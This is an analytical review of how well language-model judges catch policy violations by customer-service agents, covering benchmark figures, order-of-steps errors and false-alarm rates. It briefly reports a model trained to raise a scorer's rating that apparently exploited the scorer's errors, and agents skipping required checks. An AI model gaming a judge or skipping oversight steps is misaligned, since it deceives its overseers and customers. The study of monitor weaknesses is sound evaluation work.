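| Who wrote the messages | Annotators | ComplianceScorer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that sees completed actions | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
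| Model that also predicts the next action | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Model trained to raise the score | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Human agents | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

Min and colleagues describe the correlation as moderate, which overstates it. Squared, these figures mean that the scores account for only 4% to 17% of the variation in the annotators' ratings. The scorer's averages were also higher than the annotators' in every row. The size of the gap is uncertain because the annotators had to choose 0 or 1, while the scorer could also give values in between. The gap was widest for the model trained to raise the score, as one would expect if that model had learned to exploit the scorer's errors.

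### How many violations newer judges miss

General-purpose language models can read the whole policy, so they don't have ComplianceScorer's main handicap. CompliBench is the best test of how well they use it. Most of its violations concern content, not order. Yang and colleagues report these detection rates, averaged over four runs:

| Judge | Released | Healthcare | Insurance | Airlines | Missed overall |
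|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 57% | 55% | 51% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 78% | 84% | 81% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 90% | 89% | 82% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 6% |

The last column averages the three industries, weighted by the number of violations in each. GPT-4o passed nearly half of all violations, GPT-4o mini almost four in five, and Gemini 3 Pro about one in 17. Two open-weight models from early 2026, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, passed only 10% and 11%, fewer than GPT-5. But Kimi K2.5 was less accurate on compliant turns, where it gave the right rule and verdict 73% to 79% of the time, compared with about 92% for GPT-5. Some of its extra detections may come from a tendency to flag more responses, whether or not they break a rule.

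Nobody appears to have published a rerun of CompliBench on later models. Newer models have replaced all four judges in the table, and the improvement from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro suggests that current models miss even fewer violations. The test also leaves out most blatant violations, though it gives a judge credit for flagging a message even when the judge's reason is wrong.

TOD-ProcBench can't fill the gap, because Ghazarian and colleagues report only overall accuracy. Let f be the share of violations that the judge passes and g the share of compliant replies that it rejects. Half of the items are violations, so

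accuracy = 1 − (f + g)/2.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge in that test, was 76.1% accurate, which makes f + g about 48%. It could have passed almost half of the violations and rejected no good replies, or passed no violations and rejected almost half of the good replies, and a company would use those two judges very differently.

### Accepting a similar action

Of the 256 GPT-5 errors on violating turns that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 180 were misattributions. Two other causes account for 74 of the remaining 76:

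| Cause | Insurance | Healthcare | Airlines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a similar but different action | 11 | 5 | 25 | 41 |
| Ignored key evidence | 0 | 31 | 2 | 33 |

In the first group, GPT-5 had found the right rule but accepted a response that didn't satisfy it. For example, an agent might continue the conversation when the rule requires a transfer to a person. The customer may get the same help, which makes the reply look acceptable. But the company may require the transfer for a reason unrelated to whether the agent can answer, such as a limit on who can decide a claim.

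The example that Yang and colleagues print, about a damaged wheelchair, is not a good one. The rule required a transfer to "a human agent or claims workflow", and GPT-5 accepted a response in which the agent began taking down the claim.

Yang and colleagues object that handling a claim in an automated chat is not the same as transferring the caller to a human agent, which they say the rule "specifically required", but the rule also allowed a transfer to a claims workflow. Their stronger objection is that the agent made no transfer, which both options require. However, it is unclear what a transfer to an automated workflow would look like in a transcript, since the caller might stay in the same conversation and answer the same questions about the damage. The judge would need to know how the airline's systems are arranged to tell whether a transfer had happened.

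The rule also may not have applied. It covers callers who request "compensation/claims decisions", but this caller only asked how to report and process a claim, which is arguably not yet a request for compensation or a decision. GPT-5 also did not address this.

The test counts the reply as a violation because the agent was following an altered rule, but the original rule is ambiguous and the reply may comply with it. GPT-5's verdict is therefore better described as disputed than as wrong. If the original rule had said only "transfer to a human agent", the reply would clearly have violated it, and passing it would have been a false acceptance.

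Cao found the same problem in tests of agents, where gaps in τ²-bench's policies made defensible actions count as failures. CompliBench's airline conversations draw on a shared pool of rules, so a single ambiguous rule about transfers may account for errors in several of the 25 airline cases. Yang and colleagues don't break the errors down by rule.

### Overlooking what is missing

The second group in the table is almost entirely from healthcare, where GPT-5 did not flag actions that were clearly missing. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent who did not ask for a document upload.

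Suppose a policy requires the agent to tell a caller that an authorisation is incomplete and to ask for the missing document. The agent politely explains that the authorisation is incomplete and offers to help with anything else, but never asks for the document. A judge that only looks for mistakes in the reply will find none, because every sentence is true and consistent with the policy. To notice the omission, the judge has to list what the policy requires and check the reply for each item.

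Unlike an omission, a wrong number puts something in the reply that conflicts with the policy. This may be why the two kinds of error are so unevenly spread. If healthcare rules more often require several things at once, replies have more chances to satisfy most of a rule but omit part of it. This explanation is speculative, and a few frequently used healthcare rules could produce the same pattern.

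More recent models make similar mistakes on other tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether research reports and coding work met written requirements. In one case, all the information in a report had to come from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the report because its stated time frame was correct, but missed older evidence in the text. In another case, Qwen3.5-27B passed a table row that contained the market, the study period and the main conclusion but lacked fields that the requirement named.

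In both cases the judge accepted something that looked like compliance without checking further. A customer-service judge could likewise pass an agent who says "I'll verify your identity first" and then asks for only one of the two details the policy requires. These cases are illustrations selected in the study, so they show that 2026 models still make such errors but not how often.

### Whether judges lean towards acceptance

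Yang and colleagues conclude from their review that GPT-5 is too strict on compliant turns and too loose on violating ones. The review alone can't support this, because any wrong verdict is too strict if the turn is compliant and too loose if it is violating. Comparing how often a judge makes each kind of mistake would show whether it tends to be too strict or too loose.

Their scores allow a rough comparison. On a compliant turn, a judge loses credit if it raises a false alarm or names the wrong rule, so its false-alarm rate on those turns is at most its error rate.

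| Judge | Violations passed | Compliant turns rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43–49% | At most 10–17% |
| GPT-5 | 16–22% | At most 7–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10–18% | At most 13–22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5–9% | At most 8–12% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are clearly biased towards accepting responses on this test, while the two newer models may not be biased either way. Some of the bias comes from the test itself, because its violations were chosen for being easy to miss, but its compliant turns were not chosen for being easy to reject by mistake.

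The reward models in CompliBench differed widely as judges. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B accepted 95% to 97% of compliant turns but caught only 35% to 47% of violations. Another model, internlm2-1.8b-reward, caught 90% to 96% of violations, but this high detection rate is of little use because the model accepted only 14% to 25% of compliant turns.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that most language models were lenient judges of programming feedback. The study had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of those models. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any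 judge.

High accuracy can hide this kind of leniency. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would be correct about 92.5% of the time. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would be correct about 91% of the time. A lenient judge would also have high accuracy at a contact centre whose agents rarely break the policy.

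The 25% figure does not carry over to policy checks. GPT-4o was one of the 14 judges, and it caught more than half of the violations in CompliBench. Checking feedback on a program requires understanding what the student meant and what the code does, and many different comments could be valid, whereas a compliance judge has a written rule to compare with the reply. Jain and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether their findings hold in other fields. All 14 models also date from 2025 or earlier.

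Leniency appears to depend on the judge. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) had five models score support agents from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Gemma 4 31B gave higher average scores than the other four judges on every quality, and adherence to the workflow was one of the two qualities on which the judges differed most. The comparison shows that Gemma was more lenient than the others, but not which judge was most accurate.

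The prompt can make a judge lenient too. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, mark answers to questions about videos. The judge's prompt contained four worked examples, and the researchers varied how many of them ended in "yes". On two sets of 200 answers, which stayed the same throughout, the results were:

| Worked examples | Accepted, first set | Accepted, second set |
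|---|---|---|
| One "yes", three "no" | 58% | 64% |
| Two of each | 55–56% | 62–66% |
| Three "yes", one "no" | 86% | 83% |
| Human verdict | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With mostly "yes" examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers in the first set and wrongly rejected 7. With mostly "no" examples, the numbers of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections stayed almost equal. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already biased toward "yes", so the "yes" examples reinforced the bias and the "no" examples only offset it.

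The evidence for this is thin. Only one set of examples leaned towards "yes", and it also contained a different mix of questions from the others. The judge agreed poorly with humans whichever examples it was given. A larger model with a detailed policy might be much less sensitive to the examples. Still, the risk is easy to avoid, so a company whose prompt mainly shows good replies should add some violations. TOD-ProcBench's main prompt has the opposite imbalance, with a single example that ends in "no". In Ahmad and colleagues' tests with one example, the acceptance rate was 5 to 7 percentage points lower with a "no" example than with a "yes" example, although the model that wrote the answers also received the example.

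Judges sometimes catch every violation. *Conversation Coach* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Nova Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 on 148 artificial conversations between managers and employees. In 28 of them, the manager revealed a confidential performance rating, and each model caught all 28. The models' only mistakes were two to five false alarms each, over indirect remarks such as telling an employee that they were in the "solid performer category".

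GLM-5 missed 11% of the violations in CompliBench, and a judge with that miss rate would catch 28 out of 28 only about 4% of the time. The confidentiality test was therefore probably easier. It had one rule that always applied, and breaking it meant saying something the judge could see in the text. The judge did not have to choose a branch, compare a number or notice an omission.

*INSURE-Dial* (2026) provides similar evidence from calls between healthcare providers and insurers. It divides each call into phases, such as identifying the patient and checking coverage, and tests whether a model can judge compliance in each. Even small models did well when they were told where a phase began and ended, but they were much less reliable when they had to find the phase themselves. Comparing a passage with a rule may therefore be easier than finding the passage, and a judge that accepts a response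 with the wrong content may never have compared it with the right rule.

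## Accepting a step taken out of order

A reply can have the right content and still come too early. In the violating reply from the phone-number case, the agent tells Albert Sanders it has pulled up his account and asks what new number he would like. The policy requires both steps, the second one later, but the agent hasn't verified his identity. When an agent promises boots in three weeks, a judge can compare that figure with the policy's seven days. The reply to Sanders contains nothing like that to compare, so the judge has to search the conversation and notice that the identity check is missing.

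The judge must first identify which earlier step to look for, and the reply does not indicate which one. The judge could also mistake what has already happened for an identity check, since Sanders has given his full name and the agent has found his account. For that check, the policy requires two or three further details, such as a zip code and a PIN.

### Precedence constraints

A policy's order can be written as a set of precedence constraints. The constraint a ≺ b means that step a must be complete before the agent takes step b. If we split step 5 of the phone-number policy into taking the new number (5a) and updating the account (5b), the necessary constraints are:

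- 1 ≺ 2, because the agent needs a name or ID to find the account;
- 2 ≺ 4, because the agent needs the open account to check the customer's answers;
- 4 ≺ 5a, because the policy allows the agent to take a new number only after a successful identity check;
- 5a ≺ 5b, because the agent cannot enter a number they don't have.

Let D(h) be the set of steps that conversation h has completed, and S(r) the steps that response r carries out, as before. The check is then short:

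```
for each step b in S(r):
    for each constraint a ≺ b:
        if a is not in D(h):
            return "violation: b came before a"
return "no order violation"
```

Before the reply to Sanders, the agent had completed steps 1 and 2, so D(h) = {1, 2}. The reply takes step 5a, so S(r) = {5a}. It violates the policy because step 4 must come before step 5a (4 ≺ 5a) and has not been done. Step 3, asking for the current number, is also missing, but no constraint requires it before another step. If the agent had asked for a zip code instead, S(r) would be {4}. Step 4 directly requires only step 2, which is complete, so that reply would pass.

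The strict next-step rule effectively adds a constraint for every pair of steps in the list. Steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 5a and 5b make 15 pairs. The four constraints above imply the order of ten of these pairs. For example, 1 ≺ 2 and 2 ≺ 4 give 1 ≺ 4. The other five pairs all involve the current phone number.

The loop is easy, but filling in D(h) is not, because step 4 belongs there only if Sanders's answers matched the account.

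### Order that matters

Someone has to decide which constraints a policy contains. *PolicyGuide*, which a team at KAIST in South Korea published in August 2026, has the most careful count of them. The team split the three τ²-bench policies into single requirements and classified each by hand. They define a requirement as fixing an order if it demands an action after the outcome of another required action, such as a change in the system or a customer's answer, so that acting out of order is itself a violation.

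| Policy | Requirements | Requirements that fix an order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 43 | 2 | 4.7% |
| Retail | 28 | 1 | 3.6% |
| Telecom, in total | 50 | 27 | 54.0% |
| Telecom account policy only | 29 | 7 | 24.1% |
| Telecom support manual only | 21 | 20 | 95.2% |

The support manual is almost entirely about the order of steps because it covers troubleshooting. An agent helping a customer who can't send picture messages must first make sure the phone has service, then that mobile data works, and only then look at the messaging settings. After each fix, the agent tests again.

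Numbering the steps in a list does not by itself make their order a requirement. The telecom policy gives six numbered steps for changing a customer's plan, from establishing which line to change to confirming the price and applying the new plan. The team counted none of them as ordered, since the agent only needs to have everything in place before applying the change. The procedure for an overdue bill also has six numbered steps, and the team counted three of those as ordered. The agent has to tell the customer to look for the payment request, take the payment only after the customer accepts the request, and check that the bill is marked as paid before saying so.

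These percentages understate how often an agent can go wrong by acting too early. The team counts an identity check as an ordinary prerequisite, not as a requirement that fixes the order of steps, because the agent can do it at any time before the change it protects. The phone-number policy would therefore have few or no order-fixing requirements, even though its most dangerous error is taking steps in the wrong order. A broader class, requirements that a judge can check only against earlier dialogue or lookups, makes up 67% of the airline policy, nearly all of the retail policy and 98% of the telecom policies. This class includes the ordinary prerequisites, but also some rules unrelated to order, such as the ban on subjective recommendations.

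An agent can complete ordinary prerequisites in any order before the step that requires them, so a judge can check them all when the agent reaches that step. In a troubleshooting procedure, each step must come after the one before it, so the judge needs to check the order at every step.

Treating prerequisites as a fixed sequence leads to false alarms. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a rule requiring an agent's tool calls to follow a set order. The rule caught all 50 planted cases of a wrong tool and raised no false alarms on clean runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the test's own checker had passed.

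### Storing the position in a graph

PolicyGuide uses a language model as a verifier, which tells the agent what to do next instead of judging finished messages. To do that, the verifier has to work out how far the conversation has progressed, as a compliance judge does.

Before any conversation takes place, GPT-5.4 turns the policy into a graph. The nodes are mostly actions by the agent or the customer, and the edges are the permitted moves between them. Each node has a condition that must hold before the conversation can move past it. The three graphs have between 104 and 158 nodes, and the team checked them against the policies without editing them. Each time the customer writes, the verifier works through these steps:

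1. List the customer's open requests and look up the stored position of each. A new request starts at the graph's entry.
2. Test the condition at that node against the conversation.
3. If the condition holds, follow the matching edge and test the next node.
4. Stop at the first unmet condition and tell the agent to carry out the action that node requires.

Ordinary program code stores the new position until the next turn. A customer's statement is enough to establish what they want or agree to, but a tool result must confirm facts such as eligibility.

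With this method, the question about Sanders's new number can't pass merely because it resembles a later step, since the walk stops before reaching that step. But if whoever draws the graph copies the list as a single path, the walk stops at the current phone number, and the verifier enforces the strict next-step rule.

The team tested the parts of the system on 40 telecom tasks, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. They ran each task four times and counted it as a success only if all four attempts succeeded.

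| Set-up | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.250 |
| Agent with the graph in its own prompt, no verifier | 0.325 |
| Verifier with the raw policy text | 0.350 |
| Verifier with the graph | 0.675 |

The agent completed 10 tasks alone, 14 with a verifier that had the raw policy text, and 27 with a verifier that had the graph instead. These counts measure the agent's success, not a judge's accuracy, and nobody checked how often the verifier put the conversation at the right node. The raw-text verifier also had no graph position to store, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the graph from the benefit of storing the position.

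The graph also helped on airline tasks (0.520 to 0.620) and retail tasks (0.575 to 0.725). The larger gain in telecom fits the idea that a graph is most useful where order matters most. But retail has only one requirement that fixes the order of steps, so the graph must help in other ways, unless the six-task gain in retail was partly luck.

### An audit of the order of events

A correct final outcome doesn't show that the agent took the steps in order, so the KAIST team also audited the 160 telecom runs for each set-up. Two of the researchers independently read the policy and the support manual and wrote down the conditions and the order of events that each task required. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of checks, which cover identification, diagnosis before any fix, consent, the order of the fixes, and a final test. Both also validated a selection of runs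 and all 15 types of condition that the audit flagged.

The table includes PolicyGuard, an earlier system from the same team. It intervenes only when the agent tries to change something in the company's system.

| Set-up | Right outcome | Right outcome and procedure | Share of right outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 79 | 28 | 35% |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 | 24% |
| Agent with the graph in its own prompt | 78 | 63 | 81% |
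| Verifier with the raw policy text | 104 | 68 | 65% |
| Verifier with the graph | 142 | 90 | 63% |

The verifier with the graph produced the most runs that both completed the task and followed the procedure, 56% of all 160. However, its successful runs were no more likely to follow the procedure than those of the verifier with raw text. The agent with the graph in its own prompt had the highest share of successful runs that followed the procedure, although it completed far fewer tasks. Each percentage in the last column comes from a different set of successful runs, and the graph verifier's set probably includes harder tasks. Even so, 52 of its 142 successful runs broke at least one procedural rule, and the team did not trace why.

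The people who built PolicyGuide also wrote the checks, and they don't report how often they agreed before their discussion. That is reason for some caution about the exact counts, but the gap between 28 and 90 is too large for a few disputed rules to explain.

PolicyGuard's result shows a limit of checking an agent only when it takes an action. The premature question to Sanders changes nothing in the retailer's system, so such a check would run only when the agent tried to save the new number. In telecom support, customers often make changes on their own phones, so the agent may take no action that a guard could block. A judge that reads every message has an advantage here.

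The KAIST team makes this point formally. Let L be the set of complete conversations that follow the policy. A partial conversation h is in order if there is some continuation k such that hk belongs to L. Once a message rules out every such continuation, no later message can repair the conversation. A company may well be more forgiving, since the agent can still verify Sanders's identity before saving the number.

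### Scoring a whole sequence

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether customer-service agents follow steps in a prescribed order. Its test set, JourneyBench, has 703 simulated conversations in online retail, loan applications and telecommunications. In the loan procedure, the agent verifies the applicant's identity, reviews credit and finances, assesses the risk and then decides. An agent that skips the risk assessment can still give the customer the loan they wanted.

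The User Journey Coverage Score compares the agent's tool calls with the expected ones. Suppose the expected sequence has L calls. Let Eᵢ be the number of details the agent should supply in call i, such as an applicant's ID, and Cᵢ the number it gets right. The score for one conversation is

(C₁ + … + C_L) / (E₁ + … + E_L)

if the agent made exactly the expected calls in the expected order, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the average across conversations. An agent with the right sequence and nine of ten details correct scores 0.9. One missing, extra or misplaced call reduces that to zero, even if the agent only swapped two harmless lookups. Because all three faults score zero, the average doesn't show how many of them were faults of order.

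The results do suggest when agents go out of order. Balaji and colleagues compared an agent that had the whole procedure in its prompt with one that saw only the current step and its tools. With GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, the scores were:

| Situation | Whole procedure | Current step only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer withholds a detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |

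GPT-4o followed the steps in order equally well in both set-ups as long as nothing went wrong. When Balaji and colleagues read the low-scoring conversations, they found that the agent with the whole procedure often continued after a step had failed or lacked its input. A test of compliance judges should therefore include such conversations, for example one in which Sanders gives the wrong zip code and the agent asks for the new number anyway.

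### Skipped checks behind a correct outcome

Suppose an airline refunds cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says she booked this morning. The agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If she is telling the truth, the final record is correct. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM, calls this a near miss because the agent skipped a required check and was lucky. The agent violated the constraint "look up the date ≺ cancel".

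The method for finding near misses starts from each call that changes a booking. It uses program code generated from the policy to determine what information the agent needed for that call. It then searches the earlier tool calls to check whether the agent had obtained that information, from any suitable lookup and in any order. Six models each played the agent in 200 runs of a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline tasks. Near misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed a booking. The newest models, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, both had near misses in about 14% of these runs. The most common near miss was moving a customer onto a new flight without first checking its status.

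The KAIST team repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 as the agent, but counted calls instead of runs. With no verifier, the agent skipped a required lookup for 25% of the changes in successful airline runs and 48% in retail. PolicyGuide lowered these shares to 16% and 35%. Retail had the smallest proportion of requirements about the order of steps but the most skipped checks, so the 3.6% doesn't show that agents rarely take steps out of order in retail.

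The rate can be much lower. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that a rule-based checker flagged only 9 of 587 medical-agent runs that had passed an outcome test. In those 9, the agent had rightly ordered nothing but had not retrieved the laboratory result that justified the decision. When the researchers deliberately removed a laboratory check from 38 runs, the outcome test accepted all 38. The rule-based checker and a panel of language-model judges together caught all of them, but the combined result doesn't show how many the judges caught.

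The total number of procedural violations is a poor measure of how often an agent takes steps out of order. Sharma and colleagues found at least one violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect outcome scores, but one very common violation was writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which is unrelated to taking steps too early.

### Direct evidence about judges

No published study appears to measure how often a judge accepts an out-of-order reply in customer service. TOD-ProcBench and CompliBench do not score order separately, and PolicyGuide and JourneyBench report results for agents, not judges. The closest evidence comes from part of the IBM study and a test on surgical plans.

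Rabinovich and colleagues used a language model for the search through earlier tool calls. One of the researchers had labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7%, or about 14 for each of two agents. On Claude Sonnet 4's runs, GPT-5.1-Codex found about 10 of the 14 with no false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4 found about 11 with three false alarms. On Kimi K2.5's runs, both models found every near miss, though Claude Sonnet 4 raised some false alarms. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes on either set, but code written by GPT-5.1-Codex raised more false alarms than correct ones.

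So a language model can often detect that an earlier step is missing. But the numbers are small, and the task was easier than judging compliance because the models were told which information to look for and had structured records to search. A compliance judge has to work out the missing step from the policy and may have only the messages.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, compare order errors with content errors directly. They gave six models plans for phases of a stomach operation and asked whether each plan was valid. Surgeons had formalised the rules that determined the answers. Some plans broke only the rules on order, and others only included a step that didn't belong. The percentages fit 71 plans of the first kind and 68 of the second. These are the results for four of the models:

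| Judge | Order errors caught | Content errors caught | Valid plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11% | 85% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 91% | 84% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80% | 97% | 62% |

In one plan, the surgeon injects dye to test for leaks and only then clamps the bowel, so the dye would escape and the test would be worthless. One of the GPT models passed the plan because all the required steps were present. A customer-service judge would make the same mistake if it passed a conversation in which the agent changed the account before checking the customer's identity, just because the check was there.

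Li and colleagues withheld the full rules from the judges because those rules defined the right answers. The judges had descriptions of the steps and their phases, but had to infer the order from their own medical knowledge. A compliance judge can read the order in the policy, so it should miss fewer of these errors. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's higher detection rate is also less impressive because the model rejected 38% of the valid plans.

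## Rejecting compliant responses, and what a verdict is worth

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the company uses the verdict. If the judge checks replies before the customer sees them, a false alarm keeps the customer waiting or makes the agent model rewrite a good message. In a review of finished conversations, a false alarm gives an agent a bad mark they don't deserve. It also makes real violations harder to find, because someone has to read every flagged reply.

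### Why GPT-5 rejected good replies

Yang and colleagues sorted 208 of GPT-5's errors on compliant turns by cause. More than half were misattributions. These aren't necessarily false alarms, because GPT-5 could name the wrong rule and still judge the message compliant.

| Cause | Insurance | Healthcare | Airlines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | 62 | 31 | 26 | 119 |
| Over-strict reading of a rule | 13 | 8 | 4 | 25 |
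| Faulty reasoning, such as an invented dependency between steps | 7 | 11 | 7 | 25 |
| Missed evidence that a requirement had changed or no longer applied | 15 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Misunderstood the conversation or the rule | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Other | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

In one case, an insurance customer asks for a document covering "this year's policy term" and a billing statement from June 2026. The rule requires the agent to read back both items with "the exact timeframe". The agent repeats the customer's own words, and GPT-5 judges the response non-compliant because "this year's policy term" is not a set of dates. That reading is too strict, since the customer never gave any dates, but it isn't absurd. If the policy renews in September, "this year's policy term" could mean either of two terms.

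The caller who had already asked for documents by email is a clearer case. The agent needed only the address, and asked for it. GPT-5 wrote that the agent had "assumed email", as if the agent still needed to ask how to send the documents. Yang and colleagues put this error in a separate category of three cases, but it would fit just as well under missed evidence, so the counts in the table are only a rough guide.

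In the "effective today" case, where the agent recorded June 15, 2024 as the cancellation date, GPT-5 rejected the response partly because nobody had confirmed the date, though the rule doesn't require confirmation. Its main reason, that the date was arbitrary, makes more sense if GPT-5 wasn't given the date of the call. The caller who wanted a statement from June 2026 comes from the same test, so a judge that treated every call as recent would flag June 2024 as odd.

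The printed example of missed evidence raises doubts about the label as well as the verdict. A caller signing a claim document online asks whether they can correct mistakes, and the agent explains how. The test assigns this message to a rule that requires five troubleshooting steps, such as clearing the browser's cache. GPT-5 correctly noted that the message contained none of the five steps, and called it a violation. The reply is still good, because the caller had a question rather than a technical fault and the troubleshooting rule didn't apply. The test's method instead assumes that the agent followed the rule.

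Some apparent false alarms turn out to be real errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers to questions about documents, after planting one false claim for the answering model to pick up. Human reviewers checked 25 answers that the judge had flagged even though they avoided the planted claim. In 22 of them the judge had found a different error, and none of the 25 was clearly a false alarm. CompliBench could have the same problem, because it gives each turn one label for one rule, so a judge that flags a breach of some other rule gets no credit.

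### Too strict and too lenient at once

A judge that checks the wording of a rule and overlooks its purpose can be both too strict with good replies and too lenient with bad ones. Strictness alone would not explain both mistakes, because a judge strict enough to reject many good replies would also catch the bad ones. GPT-5 rejected the request for an email address because the agent had not asked the question in the rule. It passed the reply about the damaged wheelchair because taking down a claim sounded like the "claims workflow" in the rule, although the agent had not transferred anyone.

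A judge that checks a message against the wrong rule can also err in both directions. It can reject a good message by applying a rule that isn't relevant, or accept a premature one because it resembles a later step in the policy. Telling the judge to be stricter would catch more violations but also reject more good replies, and it wouldn't help the judge find the right rule.

### How many flags are right

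A judge's error rates don't tell a company how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on how common violations are. Suppose that 2% of an airline's replies break the policy, and that the judge has an 81% detection rate and an 8% false-alarm rate, roughly GPT-5's results on CompliBench's airline calls. In 10,000 replies, we would expect:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
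| Violations | 162 | 38 | 200 |
| Compliant replies | 784 | 9,016 | 9,800 |
| Total | 946 | 9,054 | 10,000 |

Only 162 of the 946 flags are right, about one in six. A pass is much more reliable, since only 0.4% of the passed replies are violations.

The 8% false-alarm rate is an upper bound because it comes from GPT-5's 91.65% airline score on compliant turns, which also requires the judge to name the right rule. Of the 53 airline errors that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 26 were misattributions. If GPT-5 had passed all 26 of those messages, its false-alarm rate would be about 4%, and 29% of its flags would be correct.

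A much larger share of the same judge's flags would be right on the test itself, where violations are more common. CompliBench's published averages of 3.7 violations and 16.6 turns per conversation imply a violation rate of 22%. At that rate, 74% of the flags would be right, compared with 53% if 10% of replies were violations.

Better detection hardly helps when violations are rare. Even if the judge caught all 200 violations, it would still raise 784 false alarms, and only one flag in five would be right. Making the judge more lenient would help more, but it would miss more violations. Suppose the judge scores each reply and flags those above a threshold, and that the scores of compliant and violating replies follow two bell curves of equal width. For half of its flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%, which would lower the detection rate to 48%.

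False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a conversation has nine agent messages, the false-alarm rate is 8% and errors are independent, 53% of fully compliant conversations would contain at least one flag. With a 4% false-alarm rate, 31% would. A company that marks down every agent with a flagged message would punish a lot of people who did nothing wrong.

MagicSchool AI, which makes software for schools, has had this problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of the company's judges, each of which looks for one fault in the software's answers, such as excessive praise or a mathematical error. Over six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. The second model may have missed some real faults. But on a separate set of 2,482 invented test cases, only 24 of the judges' 4,002 flags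 were right, or 0.6%. After the team recalibrated the judges, 43 of 88 flags were right. These judges weren't checking a step-by-step policy, but the same arithmetic applies to one when violations are rare.

*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) covers a flight-booking agent, which is closer to customer service. The researchers used a language-model judge for rules that need interpretation, such as getting explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Human annotators found violations in 20% of cases, and the judge reported them in 77%. It missed only 4 violations but raised 121 false alarms, so about a quarter of its flags were right. Violations were common, so this low share is mainly due to the judge rejecting about three in four compliant cases. The researchers then rescored their results with fixed rules.

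### Correcting the violation rate

A company may only want to know how often its agents break the policy, and for that it doesn't need every flag to be right. If it knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them. Let

- p be the true share of replies that are violations,
- q the share of replies that the judge flags,
- d the detection rate,
- f the false-alarm rate, or the share of compliant replies that the judge flags.

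The judge flags a share d of the violations and a share f of everything else, so

q = dp + f(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (d − f).

Suppose the judge flags 12% of replies, catches 81% of violations (d = 0.81) and wrongly flags 8% of compliant replies (f = 0.08). The estimated violation rate is then p = (0.12 − 0.08) / (0.81 − 0.08), or about 5.5%, less than half the 12% flagged. If f is 4% instead, the same 12% implies a violation rate of 10.4%. The estimate depends heavily on f, which CompliBench doesn't determine precisely.

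Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which kinds of examples people should label to narrow it.

The company has to estimate d and f from replies that people have checked, which limits the precision of the result. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that running the judge on more replies cannot remove the uncertainty in d and f. Suppose the company estimates f from 200 compliant replies and finds 16 false alarms. By the usual approximation, sampling error in f alone gives the 5.5% estimate a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 10%, even if the judge assesses a million replies. Narrowing that interval to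 plus or minus one percentage point would take nearly 5,000 checked replies.

A company that has people check 200 replies could skip the judge and count the violations directly. If the replies are a random sample and 5.5% of them are violations, the interval would be about 2% to 9%, which is narrower. The correction is therefore worthwhile mainly when the company can reuse the same d and f many times, such as for monthly figures or for several agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that such reuse assumes the judge's error rates are the same for every model it judges. That is doubtful if one agent writes short replies and another tends to merge steps.

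The rates can also change when the judge does. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to one judge's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, and the team traced the drop to the judge.

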